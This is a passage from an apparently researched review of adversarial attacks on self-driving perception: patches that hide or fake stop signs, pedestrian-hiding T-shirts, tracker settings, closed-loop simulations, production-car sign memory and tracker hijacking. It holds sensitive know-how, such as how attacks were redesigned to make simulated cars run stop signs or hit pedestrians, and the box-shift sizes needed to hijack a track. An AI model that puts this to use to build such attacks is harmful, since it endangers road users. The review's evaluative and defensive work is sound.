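The definition of a miss also matters. Researchers commonly count a person as hidden when no box overlaps the true one by at least 0.5 on the intersection-over-union scale. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that a box around just the upper body can fail that test, although a car would still brake for it. They count a person as hidden only if no box touches the true one at all. For a tracker, a miss depends on whether the box still matches the track. Autoware now sets the minimum overlap for a match at 0.0001 for most pairs of object types, where its earlier documentation mostly had 0.1 to 0.3. A badly fitting box can pass that check and restart the count if it also meets the limits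 on distance and size.

When errors persist through nearly every frame, H and R offer little protection. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attacked the YOLO v3 and v4 detectors on video from seven maps in the CARLA simulator, and fed their output to SORT and three of its more elaborate descendants. The attack altered every image for 300 consecutive frames, which mostly made the detectors report many false boxes. The paper's main score, HOTA, is the geometric mean of how accurately a system detects objects and how consistently it keeps their identities. Across the four trackers, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with YOLO v3. With YOLO v4, it fell to 25–27%.

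The result fits the arithmetic, since a false box that returns in nearly every frame soon passes any reasonable threshold H. Wu and colleagues also found that tracking was largely unaffected in the first frames, when false boxes were still rare. But they changed pixels across the whole digital image, which a printed patch can't do, and they didn't use the output to drive a simulated car. HOTA also includes detection accuracy, so part of the drop comes from the detector's own errors. When they used one fixed alteration for all frames, the false objects were mostly birds or chairs, which driving software that tracks mainly vehicles would often discard.

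### The cost of ignoring flicker

Designers have a reason to avoid a high R even if it defeats most hiding attacks, because the tracker can't distinguish a missed object from one that has gone. If a pedestrian turns into a doorway, a tracker with R at 60 can keep a predicted pedestrian moving along the pavement for two seconds. At 30 mph the car covers 27 metres in that time, and it may slow down for a pedestrian who is no longer there.

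A high H delays the response to real objects, especially when the detector misses them in many frames. YOLO v5 detected Wang and colleagues' unaltered stop sign in 52.3% of frames between 30 and 35 metres. If the frames are independent, a tracker would need about 26 of them to create a track with H at 4, and about 100 with H at 6. The car crosses that stretch in 11 frames, so with either setting the track would probably begin less than 30 metres from the sign. Raising H to screen out phantoms therefore leaves less distance for braking and makes a partly successful hiding attack more effective.

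## Stop-sign attacks run through a full driving system

The effect of a missed stop sign depends on where the car is when the detector misses it. If a car travelling at 30 mph loses the sign from 5 metres away, it is either already braking or unable to stop in time. Wang and colleagues measured how often published attacks hid a sign at each distance. They fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and counted how often it crossed the stop line. They reported no violations for any of the five combinations of attack and detector they tested.

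### From a filmed sign to a simulated car

The team picked the most effective published attacks on four detectors. None of the attacks' developers supplied source code, so the team rebuilt RP2 and FTE, and for SIB it used sign images that the developers sent. The team printed each sign at full size and filmed it beside a road on sunny days, in the same way as the clean sign, to measure its detection rate in each of the nine distance ranges.

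The rest of the experiment took place in the SVL driving simulator, on a map of San Francisco. The simulator stores the stop sign's position, so it can supply a correct detection in every frame. The team randomly discarded these detections to match the miss rate measured at each distance.

The remaining detections went to the tracker, and the planner and controller acted on the resulting tracks. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions changed what it saw next. For example, a car that brakes spends longer in each distance range and captures more frames there. The team ran 10 drives from random starting positions at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and counted a violation whenever the car passed the stop line.

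| Attack and detector | Overall per-frame success | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

### The last point at which braking can succeed

A car that travels at speed v and brakes with a constant deceleration a stops within a distance of

d = v² / 2a

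A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) needs about 15 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², which Wang and colleagues treat as the maximum deceleration. At the gentler 3.4 m/s² that they list as "safe", it needs about 26 metres.

| Speed | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | At 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

The car brakes in time if the tracker has a track of the sign at this distance, as it did in every simulated drive. The SIB attack on YOLO v3 cut the detection rate between 20 and 25 metres from 80.1% to 38.2%, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car covers those 5 metres in seven or eight frames, and a tracker with H at 4 needs only four detections in a row to create a track.

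An attack therefore has to work before the car reaches distance d. How much earlier depends on how long the tracker keeps a track without detections. If the sign already has a track, the misses must begin at a distance of at least

v² / 2a + v × T

where T is the time that R frames last. With T at 2 seconds, a car at 30 mph covers 27 metres before the tracker gives up, so the misses would have to begin 42 metres from the stop line. YOLO v5 couldn't find even a clean sign beyond 40 metres. An attack doesn't need to hide a sign that the detector can't see anyway, so Wang and colleagues set the outer limit at the distance where the detector starts to find the clean sign occasionally. They call the stretch between this limit and d the system-critical range. For YOLO v5 at 30 mph, it runs from roughly 35 or 40 metres down to 15.

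Even within that range, an average success rate can be a poor guide to whether the car stops. At 35 mph the car must start braking about 20 metres from the line. Averaged over the three ranges between 35 and 20 metres, FTE hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 53% of frames, yet the car always stopped. The attack's success rate fell from 96.1% between 30 and 35 metres to 11.8% between 20 and 25 metres, so the tracker could start a track in the last few metres before the car had to brake.

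### What the zeros depend on

The contrast between 71% and zero for RP2 is much less surprising than it looks, because YOLO v2 never found even the clean sign beyond 20 metres. After correction for such misses, RP2's success rate falls to just under 5%. SIB hardly affected Faster R-CNN either, hiding the sign in 46.8% of frames between 40 and 45 metres and in none at closer range. Wang and colleagues suspect that their copy of the detector differed from the one attacked in the SIB paper. So in two of the five combinations, the attack caused very few errors for the car to handle.

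The clean-sign results also limit what can be concluded from the zeros. The paper's first results table lists no violations with clean or altered signs at any of the three speeds. A later table omits RP2 at 30 and 35 mph and FTE on YOLO v3 at 35 mph because, according to the text, it includes only cases in which the car never ran the clean sign. This is hard to reconcile with the first table. The later table seems more likely to be right, because a car at 30 mph has to react by the time it is 15 metres from the sign, and YOLO v2 detected the clean sign in only 31.3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If the same exclusions apply to SIB on YOLO v3, 11 of the 15 combinations of attack, detector and speed had a reliable clean baseline.

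The zero violation rates also depend on hard braking. In a further test, Wang and colleagues ran the original FTE attack against YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings. When the car braked at 6 m/s², it never ran the sign. At 3.4 m/s², it ran the sign in 20% of drives with Apollo's settings, 50% with Autoware.AI's and 40% with the research tracker's.

Autoware.AI had more violations, though its lower H should start a track sooner and so lead to fewer. With only 10 drives per setting, chance may explain this. The paper also gives no clean-sign results for gentle braking, where some violations would probably have occurred without an attack. A car at 35 mph that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 found the clean sign in only 25.3% of frames between 35 and 40 metres.

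The simple formula predicts that the attacked car would fail to stop every time, because the detector never found the FTE sign beyond 35 metres. The simulated car stopped in at least half of the drives, so it must have braked harder than the nominal figure or had more room than the formula assumes. The test still shows that an unmodified published attack could coincide with missed stops when the planner was set to favour gentle braking.

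### Attacks redesigned for the critical range

Wang and colleagues then modified the attacks and called the new version SysAdv. In the views used to optimize the pattern, they matched the mix of sign sizes to the frames that a moving car records and limited the sizes to those that the camera sees within the critical range. They printed the new signs, filmed them in the same way and repeated the simulated drives.

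| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Together, the two changes raised violations by about 70 percentage points on average, more than the sum of their separate effects (20 points for the first and 28 for the second). At 35 mph, the redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 90% to 100% of drives with every combination of tracker settings and braking.

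This effect is hard to predict from the detector-level averages. FTE's overall success rate against YOLO v5 rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, but between 20 and 25 metres it rose from 11.8% to 93.4%, which removed the detections that had let the car stop at 35 mph. The paper's averages for the critical range, 26.6% before the redesign and 57.4% after, understate the change. They match an average that starts at 5 metres, which is too close for a car to stop at any of the tested speeds. Between 20 and 35 metres, the redesign raised the average from 53% to 98%.

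The redesigned FTE pattern caused no violations at 25 mph because it was still weak at close range. At that speed the car can wait until it is 10 metres from the line to brake, and the pattern hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. After the team adjusted the pattern further, the violation rate rose to 10%.

Attacks that are stronger at one distance seem to be weaker at another. In a purely simulated comparison, a version of RP2 made for the full range of sign sizes hid the sign in 98.6% of frames between 4 and 5 metres but in none between 10 and 15 metres. A version made only for small signs hid it in 6.7% and 68.3% of frames at those distances. The first version would do well in a close-range test but would be useless against a car at 25 mph.

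### Collisions with pedestrians

The team also tested the patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. They counted an attack as successful if the vehicle hit the pedestrian, and again ran 10 drives per setting.

| Speed | YOLO v2, original / redesigned | YOLO v3, original / redesigned | YOLO v5, original / redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
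| 35 mph | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

The original T-shirt, designed without accounting for trackers or braking, led to collisions in 42 of 90 drives (47%). The redesigned T-shirt raised the rate to 82%. The paper's conclusion that no representative earlier attack had any system-level effect therefore holds only for its stop-sign tests.

The T-shirt happened to work at the right distances, because YOLO v2's misses came mostly before the point where a car at 30 mph has to start braking. But Wang and colleagues report no collision rates for pedestrians in ordinary clothes. YOLO v2 was the worst of the four detectors at finding distant stop signs, and if it was equally poor with pedestrians, the car might have hit some of them even without the T-shirt. With YOLO v5 alone, the original T-shirt led to collisions in 7 of 30 drives.

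### Injected detections and older detectors

Randomly removing detections keeps the measured rates but simplifies the errors. Every remaining detection has a perfectly placed box, whereas a real detector's boxes shift from frame to frame and sometimes fit too badly to match a track. The rates came from one phone in sunny weather, so the results don't cover rain, dusk or a different camera. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real driving systems is still unclear.

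The detectors date from 2015 to 2020, and their age probably affects the two main findings in different ways. A detector that can only detect nearby signs has a short critical range, which makes a redesigned attack easier. RP2 had to hide the sign from YOLO v2 over a few metres to cause a violation in every drive at 25 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the clean sign in every frame out to 45 metres, so an attack on it would have to work over a much longer distance. The team chose the YOLO models because they run faster, and didn't test a redesigned attack on Faster R-CNN. All the redesigned attacks were white-box.

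### Other closed-loop tests

Few groups have tried to repeat these experiments. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to test on physical hardware, but the small cars it uses follow lanes and don't stop at signs.

The closest comparison is an earlier study with several of the same researchers. In *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed altered signs directly in the SVL simulator and drove the simulated car at 10 to 30 mph, with H at 4, R at 40 and 20 frames a second. RP2 caused no violations, and neither did SIB, whose detection failures they sampled from its published success rates. ShapeShifter, an attack on Faster R-CNN, made the car miss every stop at 10 mph with two of three versions of the driving software, but it caused no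 missed stops at 15 mph or more.

The distance formula fits this result well. With T at 2 seconds and the study's planned deceleration of 3.4 m/s², the misses have to begin 12 metres from the line at 10 mph, 20 metres at 15 mph and 53 metres at 30 mph. ShapeShifter worked best within 10 metres, and a slow car spent enough frames at that range for the attack to delete the track before braking had to start.

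Shen and colleagues also write that their planner accelerates back to the desired speed when a track disappears during braking. The definition of the critical range does not account for this. With a low R, a pattern that works only at close range could make a braking car speed up again.

In *AdROD*, a study of a defence against patches, an independent group (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) put a SysAdv patch on a simulated stop sign and drove towards it at 20 to 40 km/h (12 to 25 mph). Their car begins to stop after three detections within a short period, two of them in consecutive frames. It always stopped safely for the clean sign. With the patch and no defence, it missed stops more often as speed rose. At 40 km/h it missed more than 50% of stops in one setting, and still missed more than 10% after the team fully matched the patch's brightness to its surroundings.

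Higher speed helped the SysAdv patch but hindered ShapeShifter. The patch had to prevent three detections, and a fast approach left fewer chances for them to occur. ShapeShifter had to delete an existing track, which took time that a slow approach provided.

The same group's outdoor test is less favourable to the attack. They fixed a printed patch to a real sign and drove towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, where the camera couldn't capture the pattern well enough. It then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, all frames between 8 and 4, and 46% between 4 and 1. At 40 km/h and 20 frames a second, a car records about 14 frames between 20 and 12 metres. If the detector finds the sign in those frames, the simulated car's three-detection rule would trigger a stop well before the patch took effect. So, based on the outdoor results,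 the printed patch probably wouldn't have caused the missed stops seen in the simulator.

*RACF* (2026) reports trials with a small physical research car, the QCar 2, which brakes once it has accumulated enough detections of a stop sign. The attack began after the car had detected the sign steadily, and braking too late counted as a failure. The car failed in 50% of trials when it lost the sign for half a second (seven to eight frames), in 90% when it lost the sign for one second, and in all trials when it lost the sign for three seconds.

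When the patch covered 30% or 60% of the sign, the detector was less confident but still found the sign often enough for the car to brake every time. The patch succeeded only when it covered at least 90% of the sign, and at that size almost any covering might have worked. The trials are therefore better evidence of how long a car can lose track of a sign and still stop than of how powerful adversarial patterns are.

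Appearing attacks similarly depend on distance. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested three older patterns that detectors mistake for a stop sign, and none made a simulated car stop in 10 drives each. A new pattern, DiffSign, made the car stop in all 10. The paper attributes the difference mainly to detection range. In outdoor tests, YOLO v3 recognized one of the older patterns as a stop sign from no farther than about 15 metres, but recognized DiffSign from as far as 30.

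Range may not explain every failure. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes pedestrians in patterned T-shirts whom a detector often misclassified as stop signs. Several of these attacks produced a high proportion of false stop signs but didn't make the car stop. The paper leaves the reason to future work.

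## Tests on production cars that remember signs

The trackers in Wang and colleagues' simulated car dropped a stop sign within two seconds of the last detection, whereas production cars with spatial memory remember the sign until they have passed it. This should make hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, because detecting a sign once is enough for the car to store it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports the first large test of published attacks on such cars. Nearly all the attacks failed, and the research team suspected that memory was a major cause.

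### Three attacks on four cars

The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, it lists five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which one it didn't test. The study calls the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognizes only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize only speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both.

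The team chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the only printed hiding attacks that had transferred between models in physical tests. It designed each pattern against one of two substitute models, YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attack transferring to the cars. With a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, this gave 12 altered signs and 30 combinations of attack, substitute, sign and car.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. A driver approached each sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, while the researchers watched the car's display. An attack succeeded if the car didn't show the stop sign before passing it, or didn't show the speed limit at the moment of passing. The tests therefore didn't measure whether the car braked.

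| Car and sign | Kept the sign for 60 seconds | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

All four cars displayed the clean signs in every run. Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, both on C2's stop-sign function and in all three runs. They were RP2 designed against Faster R-CNN and SIB designed against YOLO v5. Each attack failed on C2 when designed against the other substitute. FTE had fooled one production car in its original paper but fooled none of these four.

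The team contrasts the 6.67% with 51.6%, the average of the transfer rates it lists for the three original papers. Part of that drop comes from a change of unit, because the original rates count frames while the car tests count whole approaches. A pattern that hides a sign in half of all frames could easily fail on every approach.

Three runs per combination isn't many. If each run had the same independent chance of success, three failures in a row would be compatible with a chance as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The team replies that a few more runs would probably change little, because no combination gave mixed results and each approach gave the car many opportunities to detect the sign. The two earlier papers it found that tested production cars each covered one model and tried each attack once.

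Map data can't explain the failures, because no map includes a temporary sign on a car-park roof. The team also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. "At least" seems too strong, because the figure counts every car sold by all five brands, including the decoy, and assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

### Keeping a sign after it has gone

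To test for memory, the researchers parked each car and showed it a normal sign for 1 or 3 seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as though the sign were still there. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot. The result was the same in all three runs for every combination of viewing time and wait.

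C1 had lost the stop sign in every run, but the shortest wait was 20 seconds, so it may keep a sign in memory for several seconds.

These cars almost have to remember speed limit signs, because they display a new limit only when they are halfway past the sign, and a forward-facing camera can no longer see it by then. Storing the sign's position as well as its type lets the car apply the limit in the right place, however slowly it approaches.

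Memory also affects how researchers have to run their tests. If a car has stored a clean sign on one pass, it may display that sign on the next pass even when the attack completely hides the altered sign from the detector. A false sign stored on an earlier pass could likewise make an appearing attack look more reliable than it is.

### From frame rates to whole approaches

Testing production cars is slow and expensive, so the team also derived a way to estimate the effect of memory from ordinary per-frame results. Suppose a car has to see a sign for t seconds to store it. At speed v it covers v × t metres in that time, so an approach of d metres contains

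m = d / (v × t)

segments of that length. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them, because the car can store the sign in any segment where the attack fails. If the segments are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances in each one.

Researchers usually measure success rates over a few fixed distance ranges, which rarely match these segments. With n ranges of equal length, each range contains m/n segments. If f₁ to fₙ are the measured per-frame success rates, the formula for hiding attacks is

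SysHA = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so its chance of success is one minus the chance of that happening:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

The RP2 results show how far these measures can be from an average. The team's six success rates for RP2 against YOLO v2 match Wang and colleagues' roadside measurements, so the table also includes their clean-sign rates. The last row applies to an approach of 30 metres at 30 mph.

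| Distance | RP2 sign missed | Clean sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 0% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| SysHA, t = 0.5 s | 2.3% | 0% |

The car covers 6.7 metres in half a second, so the approach contains about 4.5 segments, or 0.75 for each range. The six RP2 rates multiply to 0.0065, and raising that to the power of 0.75 gives 0.023, so an attack that hides the sign in 57% of frames on average would keep it off the display in only about 2% of approaches. Averaged the same way, the clean sign's success rate would be 50%, but its SysHA score is zero because the detector always finds the sign within 10 metres.

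The result depends heavily on the memory time t, which nobody has measured. The shortest viewing time in the car tests was one second, and it was always enough for the cars with memory, so t could be anything up to one second.

| Memory time t | Segments in 30 m | SysHA for RP2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 22.4 | practically 0% |
| 0.25 s | 8.9 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 s | 4.5 | 2.3% |
| 0.75 s | 3.0 | 8.2% |
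| 1 s | 2.2 | 15% |

Speed has the same effect as memory time, because the formula uses only their product. To account for the uncertainty, the team averaged over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over 20 memory times from 0.05 to 1 second. Its average for RP2 is 6.6%, while applying the formula directly to the published rates gives about 5%. The difference may come from segments that straddle two ranges, for which the team averaged the rates.

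On the same basis, FTE falls from 47.5% of frames to 5.2% of approaches. SIB falls less, from 87.1% to 45.1%, because its success rate was not as low as RP2's 10% in any distance range. The SIB sign was a new reconstruction, much stronger than the one Wang and colleagues had tested. YOLO v3 missed it in 99.2% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, compared with 9.6% for the earlier sign.

SysHA is a better measure of what the car displays than of whether it can stop in time. It counts a detection at 7 metres as a failure of the attack, though a car at 30 mph could no longer stop in time. If the formula counted only the part of the approach beyond the 15-metre stopping distance, it would give RP2 a success rate of 73% with t at 0.5 seconds. But by the same calculation, the car would also fail to store the clean sign in 76% of approaches, so RP2's 73% would reflect the short range of YOLO v2 rather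 than a successful attack.

### Whether memory explains the failures

The team suggests that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on production cars. Its main evidence is an estimate for transferred attacks. On six other research models, the printed signs hid the stop sign in 39.1% of frames on average, but the figure fell to 12.6% under SysHA, fairly close to the 6.67% from the car tests.

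The car-by-car results don't fit this explanation well. C1, the only car without lasting memory, resisted all six combinations, so lasting memory can't explain why the attacks on it failed, although retaining signs for a few seconds might have helped. Two of the attacks fooled C2, which had memory for both kinds of sign, and no attack fooled any other car. There are too few cars to rule out an effect of memory, but the results provide no evidence that cars with memory were harder to fool.

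The comparison between 12.6% and 6.67% also has a problem, because the team calculated SysHA for 25 to 35 mph but drove the cars at 5 mph, which gives a detector at least five times as long to find the sign. At 5 mph, with the average transfer rates from the six models and the longest memory time of 1 second, the formula gives an attack about a two-in-a-million chance of success, yet two attacks succeeded every time. C2's software probably missed those particular signs at practically every distance, which an average over other detectors can't predict.

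In the other failures, the pattern might have had almost no effect on the car's detector, in which case memory made no difference. Or it might have hidden the sign for most of the approach and failed briefly, in which case the attack failed because the car remembered the sign. Researchers can't tell which happened from the displays, because these show the stored sign instead of the detector's output for each frame. They could find out by uncovering an altered sign only while the car is within a certain range of distances, then checking whether the car has stored it. Repeating this for each range would show where the pattern fails.

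The team says it doesn't know why C2's stop-sign function was so vulnerable. It suggests that manufacturers may tune recognition separately for each sign type, accept more missed signs to avoid false alarms, or use older models because cars take years to develop.

### The assumption of independent segments

SysHA multiplies the segments' success rates as if the outcomes were independent. But the print, camera, sunlight and detector stay the same throughout an approach, so a pattern that works unusually well in one segment will probably work well in the next. The actual success rate of hiding attacks should therefore be higher than the product. If the outcomes were completely linked, the attack would succeed as often as it does in its weakest segment. For RP2 in the example above, that would be between 10% and 20%, instead of 2.3%.

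The car results suggest strong links of this kind, at least between runs. If every run had an independent 12.6% chance of success, about 10 of the 30 combinations would have succeeded once or twice in three runs. Instead, each altered sign worked on a given function in all three runs or in none. SysHA may therefore be more useful as a rough average over many systems than as the chance of success on one car's next approach.

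The formula also assumes that all the frames in a segment have the same outcome, because it uses the per-frame success rate as the chance of success for the whole segment. At 20 frames a second, a half-second segment has 10 frames. If those frames were independent and a single detection were enough to store the sign, the attack would have to succeed in all 10, and RP2's chance over the approach would be practically zero. If the car instead needed 10 detections in a row, the attack would have to prevent only one detection in each segment, and the same calculation would give about 69%.

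So the difficulty of a hiding attack depends on both the memory time and the number of detections the car needs within that time. The experiment with the briefly shown sign can't measure that number, because the clean sign was presumably detectable in nearly every frame.

### Why appearing attacks gain from memory

Succeeding in every segment is harder than succeeding in at least one. The team proves that SysAA is never lower than SysHA when the two attacks have the same per-frame success rates and the approach contains at least one full segment. With five segments and a success rate of 50% in each, a hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and an appearing attack in 97%. The gap closes as the per-frame rate approaches 0% or 100%.

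Memory can therefore reverse the ranking of two attacks. The SIB paper proposed a hiding pattern and an appearing pattern, and the team tested its own versions of each on research models.

| SIB pattern | Average per-frame success | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, known model | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Appearing, known model | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Hiding, transferred | 38.9% | 12.4% |
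| Appearing, transferred | 31.7% | 64.2% |

On the known model, the hiding pattern looks three times as effective as the appearing one when measured per frame, but the appearing pattern is about twice as effective once memory is taken into account. Memory also makes some refinements less valuable. Zhao and colleagues nested a small pattern inside a larger one so that an appearing attack would work both near and far. In the team's test, this raised the average per-frame rate from 67.6% to 82.8%, but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

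Range still matters for a false stop sign, because the car has to detect it early enough to brake, as in the simulated DiffSign tests. SysAA doesn't account for this. A false speed limit takes effect when the car passes it, so a detection in the last few metres can be enough.

All of these results for appearing attacks came from research models. A press release from UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, mentions nonexistent signs appearing to some vehicles, but the team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars.

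### Appearing attacks on production cars

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports such a test for DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make pictures that detectors identify as a chosen sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

The researchers drove two production cars past 60-centimetre posters on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each arrangement, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. Most tests used a false 5 km/h speed limit, and some used a false "children crossing" sign. An observer in the back seat watched the displays. After each pass, the driver left the site to clear the car's memory. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of passes.

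This fits the prediction that memory favours appearing attacks, but it is a weak test because DiffSign also worked in most individual frames and would probably have fooled many systems without memory. In outdoor tests with a false stop sign, six of seven research detectors recognized the sign at an average rate of at least 81% over distances up to 30 metres. The exception was YOLO v4, which recognized it in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. On a car with memory, even YOLO v4's detections at close range would be enough to put the sign on the display.

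The gap between 97% here and 6.67% for the hiding attacks can't be attributed to memory either, because the cars, signs and patterns all differed. Testing hiding and appearing patterns on the same cars, with and without memory, would separate these factors. The DiffSign paper also suggests that memory would raise its night-time success rate for stop signs from 47.8% of frames to 100% on a whole system, but its car tests took place in daylight.

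In an older demonstration, described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted an ordinary picture of a stop sign into half a second of an advertisement and played it on a television in the road. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in response. Since a car at normal driving speed takes longer than half a second to stop, the system probably went on responding after the picture had gone. A tracker that holds objects for a few seconds could produce the same behaviour, so this isn't evidence of spatial memory. On the project page for *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues give a shorter time, 125 milliseconds, for a similar billboard test. They also report that the Mobileye 630, a driver-warning device, issued false notifications for signs displayed this way.

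Memory creates the same imbalance for defenders. A defence against hiding attacks only has to restore detection long enough for the car to store the sign, but a defence against appearing attacks has to reject the false sign in every segment, because a single failure can store it.

### When one sign turns into another

Neither formula covers attacks that make a detector read one sign as another. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack using infrared light, which many car cameras can record but people can't see. The researchers report success rates of up to 100% in physical tests, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They informed Tesla, Mercedes, Mobileye and others about the attack.

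The effect of an attack on a car that remembers signs would depend on how the car resolves conflicting readings of the same sign. If it keeps the first reading, an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work while the car is still far away, when the camera records the least detail. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. The production-car study raises this question but leaves it to future work.

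## How tracking can prolong or magnify an error

A tracker estimates an object's motion from every box it matches to the object's track, so a misplaced box can cause errors long after the detector has recovered. Jia and colleagues exploited this in the same paper where they reported the 98% requirement for hiding attacks. Their method, tracker hijacking, gives an existing track a false velocity instead of trying to delete the track.

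### From a shifted box to a false path

Suppose a patch on the back of the hatchback makes the detector drop the correct box and report a similar one slightly to the left. The tracker matches the false box to the hatchback's track and gives the track a leftward velocity. When the patch stops working, the detector reports the hatchback in the right place again, but the track may have moved too far for the tracker to match them.

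The tracker then keeps a track that no longer matches any car and moves it along its false course for up to R frames. It leaves the real car out of its output until H consecutive detections have produced a new track. With the recommended settings, the false track lasts up to two seconds and the real car is missing for 0.2 seconds.

Jia and colleagues describe two ways to exploit tracking errors. In a "move-in" attack, a parked car with a patch seems to pull out in front of a passing vehicle, which may brake hard. In a "move-out" attack, a car ahead seems to leave the lane, and the vehicle behind may drive into it.

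A simple filter shows how the error grows. If the false box is 0.3 metres to one side in one frame, at 30 frames a second, an object would have to move sideways at 9 m/s to cover that distance. With a velocity gain of 0.2, the filter adds a fifth of that speed to the track:

false velocity = 0.2 × 0.3 m × 30 per second = 1.8 m/s

Over two seconds, the track drifts 3.6 metres, about the width of a traffic lane and 12 times the original error.

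This assumes that the real car no longer matches the track once the attack stops, but after such a small shift it probably still would match. If the filter also moves the track's position halfway towards the false box, its next prediction is 0.21 metres off. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the predicted box's overlap with the correct box is still 0.79, so the car matches the track and the false velocity falls to about 0.5 m/s.

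A successful hijacking needs a larger shift or more frames. If the tracker accepts any overlap above 0.3, it will match a box up to 0.97 metres from its prediction. One shift of that size leaves the next prediction 0.68 metres off, and the real car still matches. A second shift of the same size, measured from the new prediction, leaves the following prediction 1.55 metres off with a false velocity of more than 11 m/s, and the real car no longer matches.

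### The original experiment

Jia and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the 20 recorded clips where the hiding attack had succeeded at most 25% of the time in fewer than R frames, hijacking needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three attacked frames, it succeeded nearly every time. Move-in attacks needed fewer frames than move-out attacks. A parked car already drifts towards the edge of the image as the vehicle passes, so a false velocity towards the centre puts the track further from the car's real course.

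The team also varied the filter's measurement-noise setting, which is how much error the filter assumes in the detections. A lower value gives each new box more weight. The average stayed at two to three frames over the range normally used in practice, but when only one frame was attacked, the attack succeeded in 50% of clips at a setting of 0.1 and 30% at 0.01. This is somewhat surprising, because the lower setting should make the filter follow a false box further. The difference is only four clips, so it may be due to chance.

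The test was entirely digital. The attack used the detector's internals and the tracker's predictions, and a computer generated a new patch for each attacked frame. A printed patch can't change from frame to frame like this. The team picked the 20 clips by hand from a random sample of 100. An attack counted as successful if the real car's box no longer matched any existing track when the attack ended, so the 100% success rate doesn't measure how often a vehicle would brake or crash.

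How long the effect lasts depends on R and H. With Apollo's settings (R = 6, H = 4) at 30 frames a second, the empty track would last 0.2 seconds instead of two, and the track in the 1.8 m/s example would drift only 0.36 metres. Short track lifetimes therefore limit the damage from hijacking.

### Hijacking with a projector and a printed patch

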